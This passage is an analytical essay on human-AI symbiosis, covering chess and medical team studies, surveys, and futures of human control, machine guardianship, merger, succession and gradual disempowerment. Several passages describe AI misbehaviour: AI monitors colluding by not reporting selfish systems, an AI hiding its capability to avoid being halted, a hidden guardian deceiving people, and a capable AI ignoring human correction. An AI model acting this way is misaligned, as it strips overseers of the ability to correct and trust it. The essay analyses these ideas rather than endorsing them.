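Two years later, *Augmenting Human Intellect* by the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set out a research programme for increasing people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart credited Licklider with the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" but organised his own programme around the person. In one of his examples, an architect designs a building on a screen with a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect arranges the rooms, and the computer calculates that one window will dazzle drivers on a nearby road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

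Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained human with language, tools and methods. A change in one part can change the rest. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, and his writing got larger when he hurried. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and developed different forms of commerce and government.

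Engelbart's architect uses the computer as a tool, whereas Licklider's scientist works with it as a partner of a different kind. Because Engelbart's system serves only the human's goals, it is clearer who is in charge than in Licklider's. But Engelbart's model describes AI agents less well, since an agent that chooses its own intermediate steps and sometimes exceeds the limits its operators set is no longer much like a tool.

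The November 2026 paper *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth, without assuming that humans are in charge. AI systems help or harm people, and people's responses determine which systems get copied. For a budget program, being copied would mean that more cities adopt it.

In the model, natural selection can favour AI that benefits humans, even if helping them slows its spread at first. This can happen because systems built on the same technology may fail together, and people may first restore those that served them well. For example, if a software fault shut down the budget programs of fifty cities, the cities might repair the useful ones and abandon the rest.

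Helpful AI loses its advantage if people can't tell which systems helped them, if the AI population grows too large for people's limited resources to make a difference, or if AI no longer needs their support. Even where selection favours helpful AI, it may not make AI helpful enough for humans to survive. The paper's results follow from its model's assumptions, so they don't establish how likely any of this is. They do identify a weakness in the hope that AI will stay helpful because it developed alongside people. AI is under pressure to be helpful because it depends on people, and it depends on them less as it becomes more autonomous.

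### What a lasting symbiosis requires

A symbiosis between humans and AI can last only if:

1. each side adds something the other lacks;
2. each depends on the other;
3. neither can profitably drop the other.

Dependence describes what would happen if a partner vanished tomorrow. It doesn't determine whether dropping that partner could become profitable later, because a partner that is indispensable today may be replaceable in five years.

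An experiment with bacteria shows how mutual dependence can end. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) paired two strains of *E. coli*, each of which relied on the other for an amino acid it could not make. In normal conditions the two strains lived together for the whole experiment, about 80 generations. The researchers also exposed 48 mixed populations to high levels of salt and another 48 to a toxic chemical. Under salt, 37 populations nearly died out and then recovered, as did 41 under the chemical. In all 78 recovered populations, the same strain was the only one left, and it had evolved to live without the amino acid its partner used to supply.

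Dependence had also made the bacteria more fragile. A self-sufficient strain exposed to the same stresses did not decline towards extinction. *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability* describes a similar experiment with antibiotics. Some bacteria that needed one amino acid became independent, but none of the 540 colonies tested that needed a different amino acid did. One partner may therefore be able to become independent when the other cannot.

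A crisis could put similar pressure on a human-AI partnership, even though people, unlike bacteria, can sign contracts, pass laws and foresee a break. A city that suddenly had to cut its budget within three days might skip the human review it could afford in a normal year, and never bring it back. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* notes that natural selection pushes each partner to invest as little as possible in a mutualism. Competition could likewise push firms to spend as little as possible on the human half of a team, because a rival without human staff pays no wages.

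*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is pessimistic about symbiosis because it argues that humans have little to offer advanced AI, which could work more efficiently without them. It considers making the spread of AI systems depend heavily on people as one possible remedy. It thinks this artificial requirement could help in the short term, but expects that evolutionary pressure might eventually lead AI systems to circumvent it.

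Humans currently control things AI needs, including power stations, chip factories and the legal right to operate. This satisfies the requirement that AI depend on people, but it doesn't mean that humans add anything to decisions. Similarly, a tenant can depend on a landlord who doesn't help her with her work, and she has a reason to look for another flat.

A better answer is that humans contribute their values and their consent. More intelligent AI doesn't make these obsolete, although it could become better than a council at predicting what residents would approve. Residents' approval only matters as long as they can withhold it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) takes this into account by making mutual benefit conditional on governance. It argues that reciprocity strengthens coexistence, while arrangements that people can't reverse endanger it. A law could, for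 instance, require every city to keep the ability to run its finances without the program. This would preserve the partnership by forbidding one side to drop the other, even where that would be profitable. The partnership would therefore last only as long as people could enforce the law.

### When human corrections start to do harm

Suppose a program decides 1,000 welfare claims and an official reviews every decision. When the program is wrong, she corrects it 40% of the time. When it is right, she mistakenly overturns it 5% of the time. If the program's accuracy is *a*, the accuracy of the pair is

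pair = 0.95*a* + 0.40(1 − *a*).

The table shows what happens as the program improves and the official stays exactly as good as she was.

| Correct decisions by AI alone | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Correct decisions by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 | 35 | 785 |
| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

On balance, the official prevents 85 wrong decisions with the weakest program but adds 41 with the best, because a better program leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. She breaks even when the program's accuracy is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

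Above that level, the agency gets better results without the official's review, so the partnership no longer meets the requirement that neither side can gain by dropping the other. The pair's accuracy still rises with every improvement in the program, which may hide the problem. A manager who compares this year's results with last year's will see progress and conclude that the partnership is working. He would have to compare the pair with the program alone to discover that the official now makes the results worse.

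A more selective reviewer can stay useful for much longer. She helps if her chance of overturning a wrong decision, divided by her chance of overturning a right one, exceeds *a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the program's accuracy. This threshold is 4 at 80% accuracy, 49 at 98% and 999 at 99.9%. The careful reviewer in the earlier welfare example, who corrected 15 of 20 errors and overturned 5 of 980 correct decisions, had a ratio of about 147, so she would still help at 98% but not at 99.9%. An agency could raise the ratio by having officials review only the claims where the program is unsure or the claimant appeals. But improvement in AI may also lower it, if the remaining errors are the ones humans find hardest to spot.

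The example covers only accuracy. A claimant may value a hearing before a person even if it makes a mistake slightly more likely, and an agency may want a human to be accountable. These are reasons to have human review, but they don't make the human-machine pair more accurate.

### Human-AI teams, from chess to medicine

Chess was an early test of partnerships between strong players and strong machines. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mix of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed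 their win to a better process for working with the machines.

These results inspired many claims that human-AI teams would beat AI alone in other fields. But chess programs kept improving, and it became hard to see what the human added. In elite correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, almost every game is now a draw. The amateurs in 2005 did contribute, but largely by managing programs that had more weaknesses than later ones.

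The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The review included only experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

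Human-AI teams did better than humans alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone in each experiment, the humans or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Both results can be true of the same team, so a company that compares its staff before and after they get an AI tool will find an improvement, but may never learn that the tool alone would have done better.

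The average combines two opposite results. Teams outperformed humans alone by 0.46 when humans were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The welfare example fits this pattern, which Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate with two tasks from a single study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Humans with AI |
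|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely spot a fake hotel review had no sound basis for overruling the AI. That would be a problem for a symbiosis with superhuman AI, because humans would be just as unable to judge when to overrule it on nearly every task.

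In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the review, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses therefore come mainly from systems in which AI assists a human decision-maker, the arrangement many people prefer. Designers often add explanations of the AI's reasoning and statements of its confidence to help people judge its advice, but these made no clear difference.

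Human-AI teams might do better when they divide up the work. Only three experiments gave humans and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could be a loss. Teams also did better when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, than when choosing among fixed options. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks, which could be chance, and lost 0.27 on decisions. The difference between the two is unlikely to be chance.

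The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. The review left out tasks that neither humans nor AI can do alone, where partnership is most valuable.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chatbots have not clearly changed the pattern. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors worked through difficult decisions about patient care. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so the trial did not detect any advantage of the combination over AI alone.

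Patients did much worse than doctors. Andrew Bean and colleagues reported an experiment in the same journal in 2026 in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and tried to work out what was wrong. When chatbots were given the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. The participants failed in a different way from the welfare official. They often left out details the chatbot needed or didn't pick the right suggestion from its answers, so much of the AI's ability didn't contribute to the final decision.

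Shaw and Nave's participants did slightly better at puzzles with an unreliable chatbot than without one. All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, which had fallen well behind the best systems by late 2026. For newer systems, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished twice the share of research assignments unaided in October as in March. The company was measuring its own product, and human help would not necessarily have rescued the assignments that the agents failed to finish. Still, the estimate suggests that people are contributing less to carrying out research tasks. OpenAI's researchers continue to provide direction and judgement, much as Licklider expected people to do in the early years.

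For a council, this evidence applies to forecasting tax receipts but not to choosing between libraries and roads. If the program forecasts better than the finance office, councillors who adjust its forecasts will probably make them less accurate.

### What Americans expect from coevolution

In July 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked US adults how the coevolution of humans and AI would change essential human traits over the next decade.

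| Expected change in human traits | Share |
|---|---|
| Better and worse in fairly equal measure | 41% |
| Mostly for the worse | 25% |
| Mostly for the better | 9% |
| Little or no change | 5% |
| Don't know | 20% |

Most often, people expected a mixture of good and bad effects, while one in five had no view. Among those who expected mainly good or mainly bad effects, pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly three to one. Just over half (52%) expected the change to be deep and meaningful or revolutionary.

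The question was about how AI will affect people's abilities and character, so the answers can't show how many people want a symbiosis or who they think should lead it. The word "coevolution" may also have suggested that humans and AI will adapt to each other, which some respondents might have rejected if asked.

More educated people were more likely to expect harm, although they are usually more optimistic about new technology. The centre had asked a group of experts the same questions six months earlier, and the public was more negative than the experts about several abilities, including decision-making, problem-solving and creative thinking. AI had advanced in the meantime, which might explain some of the difference.

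People would need these abilities to remain useful partners. The argument that humans will have little to offer usually assumes that AI overtakes them while their own abilities stay the same. Many Americans also expect human abilities to decline, and a possible early case is the Polish doctors who detected fewer growths without AI after their centres had introduced it. In the welfare example, an official who loses practice and corrects only 20% of the program's errors instead of 40% stops being useful once the program is 80% accurate, rather than 89%.

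## The alternatives to symbiosis

If people stop being useful partners, a symbiosis with AI has to end or become something else. It could become any of four other arrangements that writers on the long-term future describe: lasting human control, guardianship by machines, a merger of humans with machines, or succession, in which machines replace humans as the leading agents.

### Lasting human control

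In this model, humans set the goals and keep the final say permanently, however capable AI becomes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient because humans set their goals. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, thinks fixed goals are dangerous. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences but remain unsure what those preferences are, which gives them a reason to let people stop them.

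Suppose a city's budget program estimates a 60% chance that closing two libraries would leave residents 10 points better off, and a 40% chance that it would leave them 10 points worse off. If the program acts alone, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the council decide, and councillors always know which outcome would occur, they block the closure whenever it would hurt residents. The expected benefit is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so residents are better off if the program defers.

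This reason to defer weakens as the program becomes more certain and when people make mistakes, as Russell and his colleagues recognised in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). If the program is 99% sure that the closure is good, acting alone is worth 9.8, while deferring to councillors who choose wrongly 5% of the time is worth about 9.4. A very capable machine whose only goal was to serve people could then have good reason to ignore them, so human control would have to rest on more than the machine's own reasoning.

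A ban on superhuman AI avoids that problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody can yet choose a superhuman system's goals, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and that humans would lose any conflict with such a system. They propose an international treaty and close monitoring of advanced chips.

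A ban on superhuman AI is difficult to sustain. If better methods keep reducing the computing power that such AI requires, inspectors who start with a few hundred data centres may eventually have to monitor ordinary offices. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, "1984", a human-led surveillance state permanently blocks progress toward superintelligence. In another, "Reversion", society gives up modern technology in the style of the Amish. A temporary ban, such as the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, requires less drastic measures than either, but it only postpones the choice between the models.

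Even if humans control AI, it also matters which humans do. In Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth and powerful technology, with good or bad results depending on who controls it. Most people could have as little say over the people in control as they would over an independent AI.

### Machine guardianship

A guardian AI rules for the benefit of humans. Tegmark describes two versions. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. The "protector god" maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

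Supporters of AI rule can combine the argument from competence with a claim about motive, arguing that people gain by letting AI rule if it governs better than they do and cares about them. According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. On that view, guardianship may be the only safe way for humans to live with something much more capable than they are.

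The main problem is that nobody can correct a guardian that turns out to be wrong. Popular approval gives little protection, because an AI that runs the schools and the media can shape what people approve of. People can't consent to a protector god they don't know exists. It preserves only their feeling of control, which lasts as long as the deception works.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even to a guardian that never made a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used, as with a slave whose master is kind. In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate. The zookeeper treats people differently from the benevolent dictator, but under both they lack the power to change their ruler.

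One possible solution is a guardian AI that accepts correction. Mohseni shows that humans who value being able to correct AI stay better off than they were before AI only if it cares enough about them to accept correction. But if people can overrule the guardian whenever they like, they are still in control, and the AI is a very capable administrator.

### Merger of humans with machines

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to avoid being outranked by AI by merging with it. He makes this case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades, and he expects this to continue. He predicts that in the 2030s microscopic devices in the brain will connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers outside the body, and that by 2045 this combination will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold.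 He argues that people will remain themselves because the change will be gradual and the body already replaces its own material all the time.

If he is right, asking whether humans or AI should have the final say will make little sense, because the same minds will be both human and AI. But a merged mind could have the same problem that threatens a symbiosis. If the machine part does a million times as much thinking as the biological part, the biological part contributes almost nothing, and anyone who wants faster results has a reason to bypass it. Even if we call the whole system "human", the person's old values may no longer guide it.

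A company that supplies the machine part could change its software, raise the subscription price or switch it off, which would give it more power over the customer than any vendor has over a city. People would also need to upgrade as quickly as AI improves, but implants need years of testing in patients, while developers can release a new AI model within months. Unless AI development slows down, AI may still outrank humans by the time they are ready to merge.

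### Succession

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines will inherit the world from humans, much as children do from their parents. Culture already passes on knowledge without genes, and he expected machines to carry culture forward without human bodies. He thought people could take pride in such descendants. In Tegmark's "descendants" scenario, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people feel happy, like parents whose child achieves what they could only dream of.

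Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a four-step argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

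Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. The fourth step of his argument is doubtful, because intelligence is only one source of power. Professors don't usually govern their countries, and people currently control the electricity and chips that AI needs. Even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. He has argued separately that people should welcome and prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

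Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, would approve of AI taking over only if it were a "worthy successor", which he defines as a machine so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Power alone would not qualify a machine, so somebody would have to check for moral value before handing over control. If a machine has no experiences, a universe full of its achievements might contain nobody who benefits from them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. There is not yet an accepted test for whether a machine has experiences.

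Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, defends gradual and peaceful disempowerment in a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*. He notes that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that people generally don't regard this as a bad thing. The comparison is a good argument against the view that a group deserves power simply because it has always had it. But aristocrats could still live as citizens under human governments, which depended on people much like them. Humans would need some other assurance that machines would treat them well after taking over, and without it, people could reasonably refuse to step aside.

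### The five models compared

| Model | Who sets the goals | Who has the final say | What role humans keep | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiosis | Humans at first, perhaps both later | Not settled by the model | Partners who contribute to decisions | Each side's need for the other |
| Human control | Humans, or the few who control AI | Humans | Rulers, with AI as a tool | Technical limits and law, including a ban if necessary |
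| Guardianship | AI, on behalf of humans | AI | Protected subjects | The AI's care for humans |
| Merger | Merged minds | Merged minds, or whoever controls their machine parts | A component of something larger | Upgrades that keep pace with AI |
| Succession | Machines | Machines | Ancestors, possibly extinct | The machines' greater power |

Guardianship and succession give machines the same authority, so the difference for humans depends entirely on the machines' goals. Symbiosis is the only one of the five models that doesn't specify whether humans or machines have the final say when they disagree, which may make it attractive to people who would reject each other's version of it.

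### Does symbiosis turn into one of the others?

Mohseni uses a mathematical model of bargaining to test whether mutual benefit can last as AI becomes far more capable. In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. A relationship counts as mutualism only if it leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other, which for humans means better off than before AI.

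The outcome depends on how much AI still needs people. Let *θ* be the share of its full output that AI could produce with no human cooperation, and *x* the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about people will pay for their cooperation only what it is worth, which is 1 − *θ* of its output. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

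*θ* < 1 − *x*.

If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, humans need a fifth of them in Mohseni's formula, so *x* = 0.2. When AI can produce 70% of its output alone, human cooperation is worth the other 30%, and both sides can gain. At 90%, cooperation is worth only 10%, and no deal can give humans their fifth without leaving AI worse off than it would be alone. The model also requires that 20% be enough to keep human labour and institutions running. The condition doesn't include the AI's capability, so a very powerful AI could remain a partner if it still needed people.

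Humans and AI could reach a deal that both accept but that leaves humans worse off than if they had never encountered AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If AI outbids humans for land and energy, what humans would get without a deal could be less than they had before AI. An AI with enough bargaining power can then push humans below their old standard of living, even while it depends on them completely.

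Once AI no longer needs humans, they stay above the baseline only if it cares about them or if they can still impose large costs on it. Mohseni measures care on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that AI wants only what benefits humans. Its minimum level is

*κx* / (*κx* + 0.632),

where *κ* is how much AI can achieve with all the resources and 0.632 is human welfare before AI. With *x* = 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 if *κ* is 10, 0.97 if it is 100 and 0.997 if it is 1,000. The numbers depend on the units chosen, but the direction doesn't. The more AI could do with the resources, the more it gives up by leaving some to people.

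This result assumes that AI's goals are insatiable. If AI made human resources more productive as fast as its own capability rose, *x* would shrink as *κ* grew and the minimum would stop rising. An AI with modest goals might also get everything it wanted without taking what people have. Mohseni accepts both points but replies that an AI that can leave people alone has no reason to keep helping them.

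Some very unequal partners in nature stay together. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which now controls them. Domestic animals depend on humans for breeding and care. In both cases the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction, and the weaker partner's numbers can fall quickly when that need ends. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If the comparison holds for humans and AI, humans would be the domesticated partner, and their symbiosis with AI would already be a guardianship.

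Copying can also favor AI systems that leave less for humans. Suppose some systems leave 20% of resources to humans, selfish ones leave nothing, and systems that keep more resources spread faster. If monitors catch 80% of the selfish systems and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. This is more than the 20% a selfish system gains, so selfish systems die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, the selfish ones won't report offenders, so detection gets worse as selfishness spreads. In Mohseni's model, selfish systems then take over once they pass 1 − 0.2 / 0.4 = 50% of the population.

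People who foresee this might halt AI development while they still have leverage, which would turn the symbiosis into human control. Halting could leave both sides worse off if continuing would have benefited both, but an AI that will become stronger can't easily commit to keeping the current terms. Humans would also need to know when to stop. If they halt any AI that proves highly capable, even a well-meaning AI has a reason to hide its ability.

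Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, the symbiosis may last. But mutual benefit doesn't last by itself, so a symbiosis needs other support once AI no longer needs humans.

### How humans could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

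1. The economy, culture and the state serve human interests reasonably well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles, and competition will push organisations to use it.
4. As the systems come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases will have less influence.
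5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. For example, firms that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion.
6. Humans could therefore lose nearly all influence over society, permanently, and perhaps the resources they need to survive.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Some regimes have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work of the soldiers and clerks, and taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, the government can ignore the public more safely, even if it still holds elections.

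Ideas that make a community idle or self-destructive tend to weaken it, so they have rarely spread far. If AI produces most of the wealth and most of the writing, harmful ideas could spread without making anyone poorer. These could include the idea that handing power to AI as fast as possible is good.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to states that live on oil revenue and have little incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any. This suggests that the order of events matters, which fits the paper's recommendation to tax AI use before governments lose their reason to share the proceeds.

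#### Ownership and tax

The main economic reply is that people can lose their wages but keep their wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described set of rough notes, points out that humans own the companies, land and machines, so the income from them will go to humans by default. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. If AI earned 60% of all income and paid half of it in tax, humans would still receive 70%, with 40% from their own income and 30% from the tax.

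The notes concede that a small minority would own most of this wealth, so they expect a few humans to hold power, rather than all humans to lose it. They ask how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could be disempowered against their will if truthful AI advisers were warning them. The author guesses that such a loss of power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. For people outside that group, though, it may not matter much whether power goes to AI or to a few other humans.

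Property also depends on a state that will enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can still live on her wages, but somebody who has only shares has nothing left if the government confiscates them. Formal rights can also become empty. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. But British kings knew they were losing power, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to take it from them, which suggests that people with real power fight to keep it.

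#### Law

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents so that courts can hold them liable. It considers the objection that such companies could come to control much of the economy, and answers that the remedy is political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that winning an election will achieve less, even if elections continue.

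AI may also change the law from within. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expects AI agents to become subjects of law and to help produce and enforce it. It warns that this gradual coevolution of AI and law might disempower humans even if AI never receives broad legal rights. For example, a city council could still be free to pass any bylaw, but AI would draft and interpret the bylaws and decide whom to fine.

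Other legal scholars propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. Mohseni objects that these gains disappear once AI needs nothing that humans sell. After that, a law can protect people only if whoever enforces it wants to. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on its goals, as they would under a guardian.

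#### Demand for humans

People may keep wanting other people to do certain things. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes "moral limits" to automation, which are tasks that people believe require human moral judgement. Much of the evidence on attitudes supports this. For instance, most participants in the 2026 Global Dialogues would never let AI set a criminal sentence. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects people's care for other people to give humans a lasting advantage over AI.

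Of these replies, this one depends most directly on public attitudes, which is a weakness because attitudes can change. The Knight essay considers how far these limits will hold as AI becomes more capable. A generation that grew up with accurate machine judges might find human ones careless. Demand also has little effect without money or votes, so it can't protect people who have lost both. And a court could satisfy the demand for human judges with a judge who signs whatever the AI recommends.

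The economist Noah Smith gives a different reason why humans may stay employed, even if AI is better at every job. Computing power is scarce, and its owners will use it where it earns most. If an hour of computing earns $1,000 in drug research and $50 in bookkeeping, it makes sense to use it for drug research and hire a human bookkeeper. Smith says this may not hold if the energy and land that support the bookkeeper could run more computers, because the owners might earn more by outbidding her for those resources.

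#### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse. People who see themselves losing power will organise, strike, vote and perhaps fight, and any of these could slow or reverse the process. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI may disrupt society before the technology does, and calls this disruption a "social singularity".

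The events of 2026 give this some support. Anger about AI rose, and some AI executives called for slower development before most of the predicted losses had occurred. But several forms of resistance depend on leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and hard to see.

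*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the timing as less worrying, arguing that because the process is slow, people will understand it better as it develops and can use AI to help them respond. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad if the AI shares human goals, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This second argument gives up on human control and defends guardianship, which leaves the problem of how to correct a guardian whose goals turn out to be slightly wrong.

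Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments and markets depend on human work, which gives people influence. None of the replies shows that people would keep this influence if their work were no longer needed. The replies do weaken the claim that all humans would lose out together. It is easier to see how most people could lose influence to a small group that owns and directs AI.

### Which future people prefer

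*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the first 14,866 people's answers to a survey that the Future of Life Institute put online in 2017 to accompany Tegmark's book. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The survey is a rare attempt to ask about such futures directly, but the respondents selected themselves, and many probably came because they had heard of the book. Their answers don't measure what the public wanted in 2017 or what it wants now, after several years of chatbots and AI agents.

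More recent polls cover the models one at a time. In the 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, most US adults wanted superhuman AI either never or only after proof of safety, a result that favours human control. Rasmussen's question about AI control of public policy comes closest to guardianship, and about four in ten likely voters under 40 supported such control. Hardly anyone in the 2026 Global Dialogues wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, but unlike the Rasmussen voters, they could choose help from AI instead.

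In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 10,260 US adults about a small step toward merger, brain chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, and 56% thought it would be a bad idea. Kurzweil's proposal goes much further, so support for it might be lower still. However, people who expected AI to outrank them without the chips might see the chips differently.

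None of these questions included succession as a possible answer. Opposition to human extinction is weak evidence of opposition to succession, because the successors Moravec described could replace humans as leaders without killing them. Support for AI assistance also doesn't imply support for a lasting symbiosis.

Experts have said more about what they expect than about what they want. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) surveyed technologists, executives, researchers and activists in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It asked whether, by 2035, designers would make smart machines, bots and AI systems that let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

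The pessimists argued that powerful companies and governments have little reason to give people more control, and that most people prefer convenience. The optimists expected customers to demand control and regulators to require it. The sample was not random, so the split can't represent expert opinion in general. The question was also about everyday control over technology, not who should govern. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University predicted that society would be asking "which humans are in control", which is closer to a worry about concentrated power than about rule by machines.

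*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on a similar canvass, which Elon University ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The university invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 took part. Of these, 56% thought that AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions once it was significantly more advanced. The match with the 2022 figure is a coincidence, because the questions differ. A search engine already influences many decisions without controlling them, so someone who expects humans to stay in control could give the same answer as someone who expects AI to dominate.

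The experts were almost evenly divided on whether people would like the result, with 33% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 31% the reverse and 33% equal amounts. Many hoped for a symbiosis that would achieve far more than people or AI could alone. One of them, John Smart, wants AI systems to be "healthy symbiotes, not oppressed servants" and expects them to gain rights eventually. But in the future he describes as particularly positive, individual humans still control the vast majority of the systems with rights.
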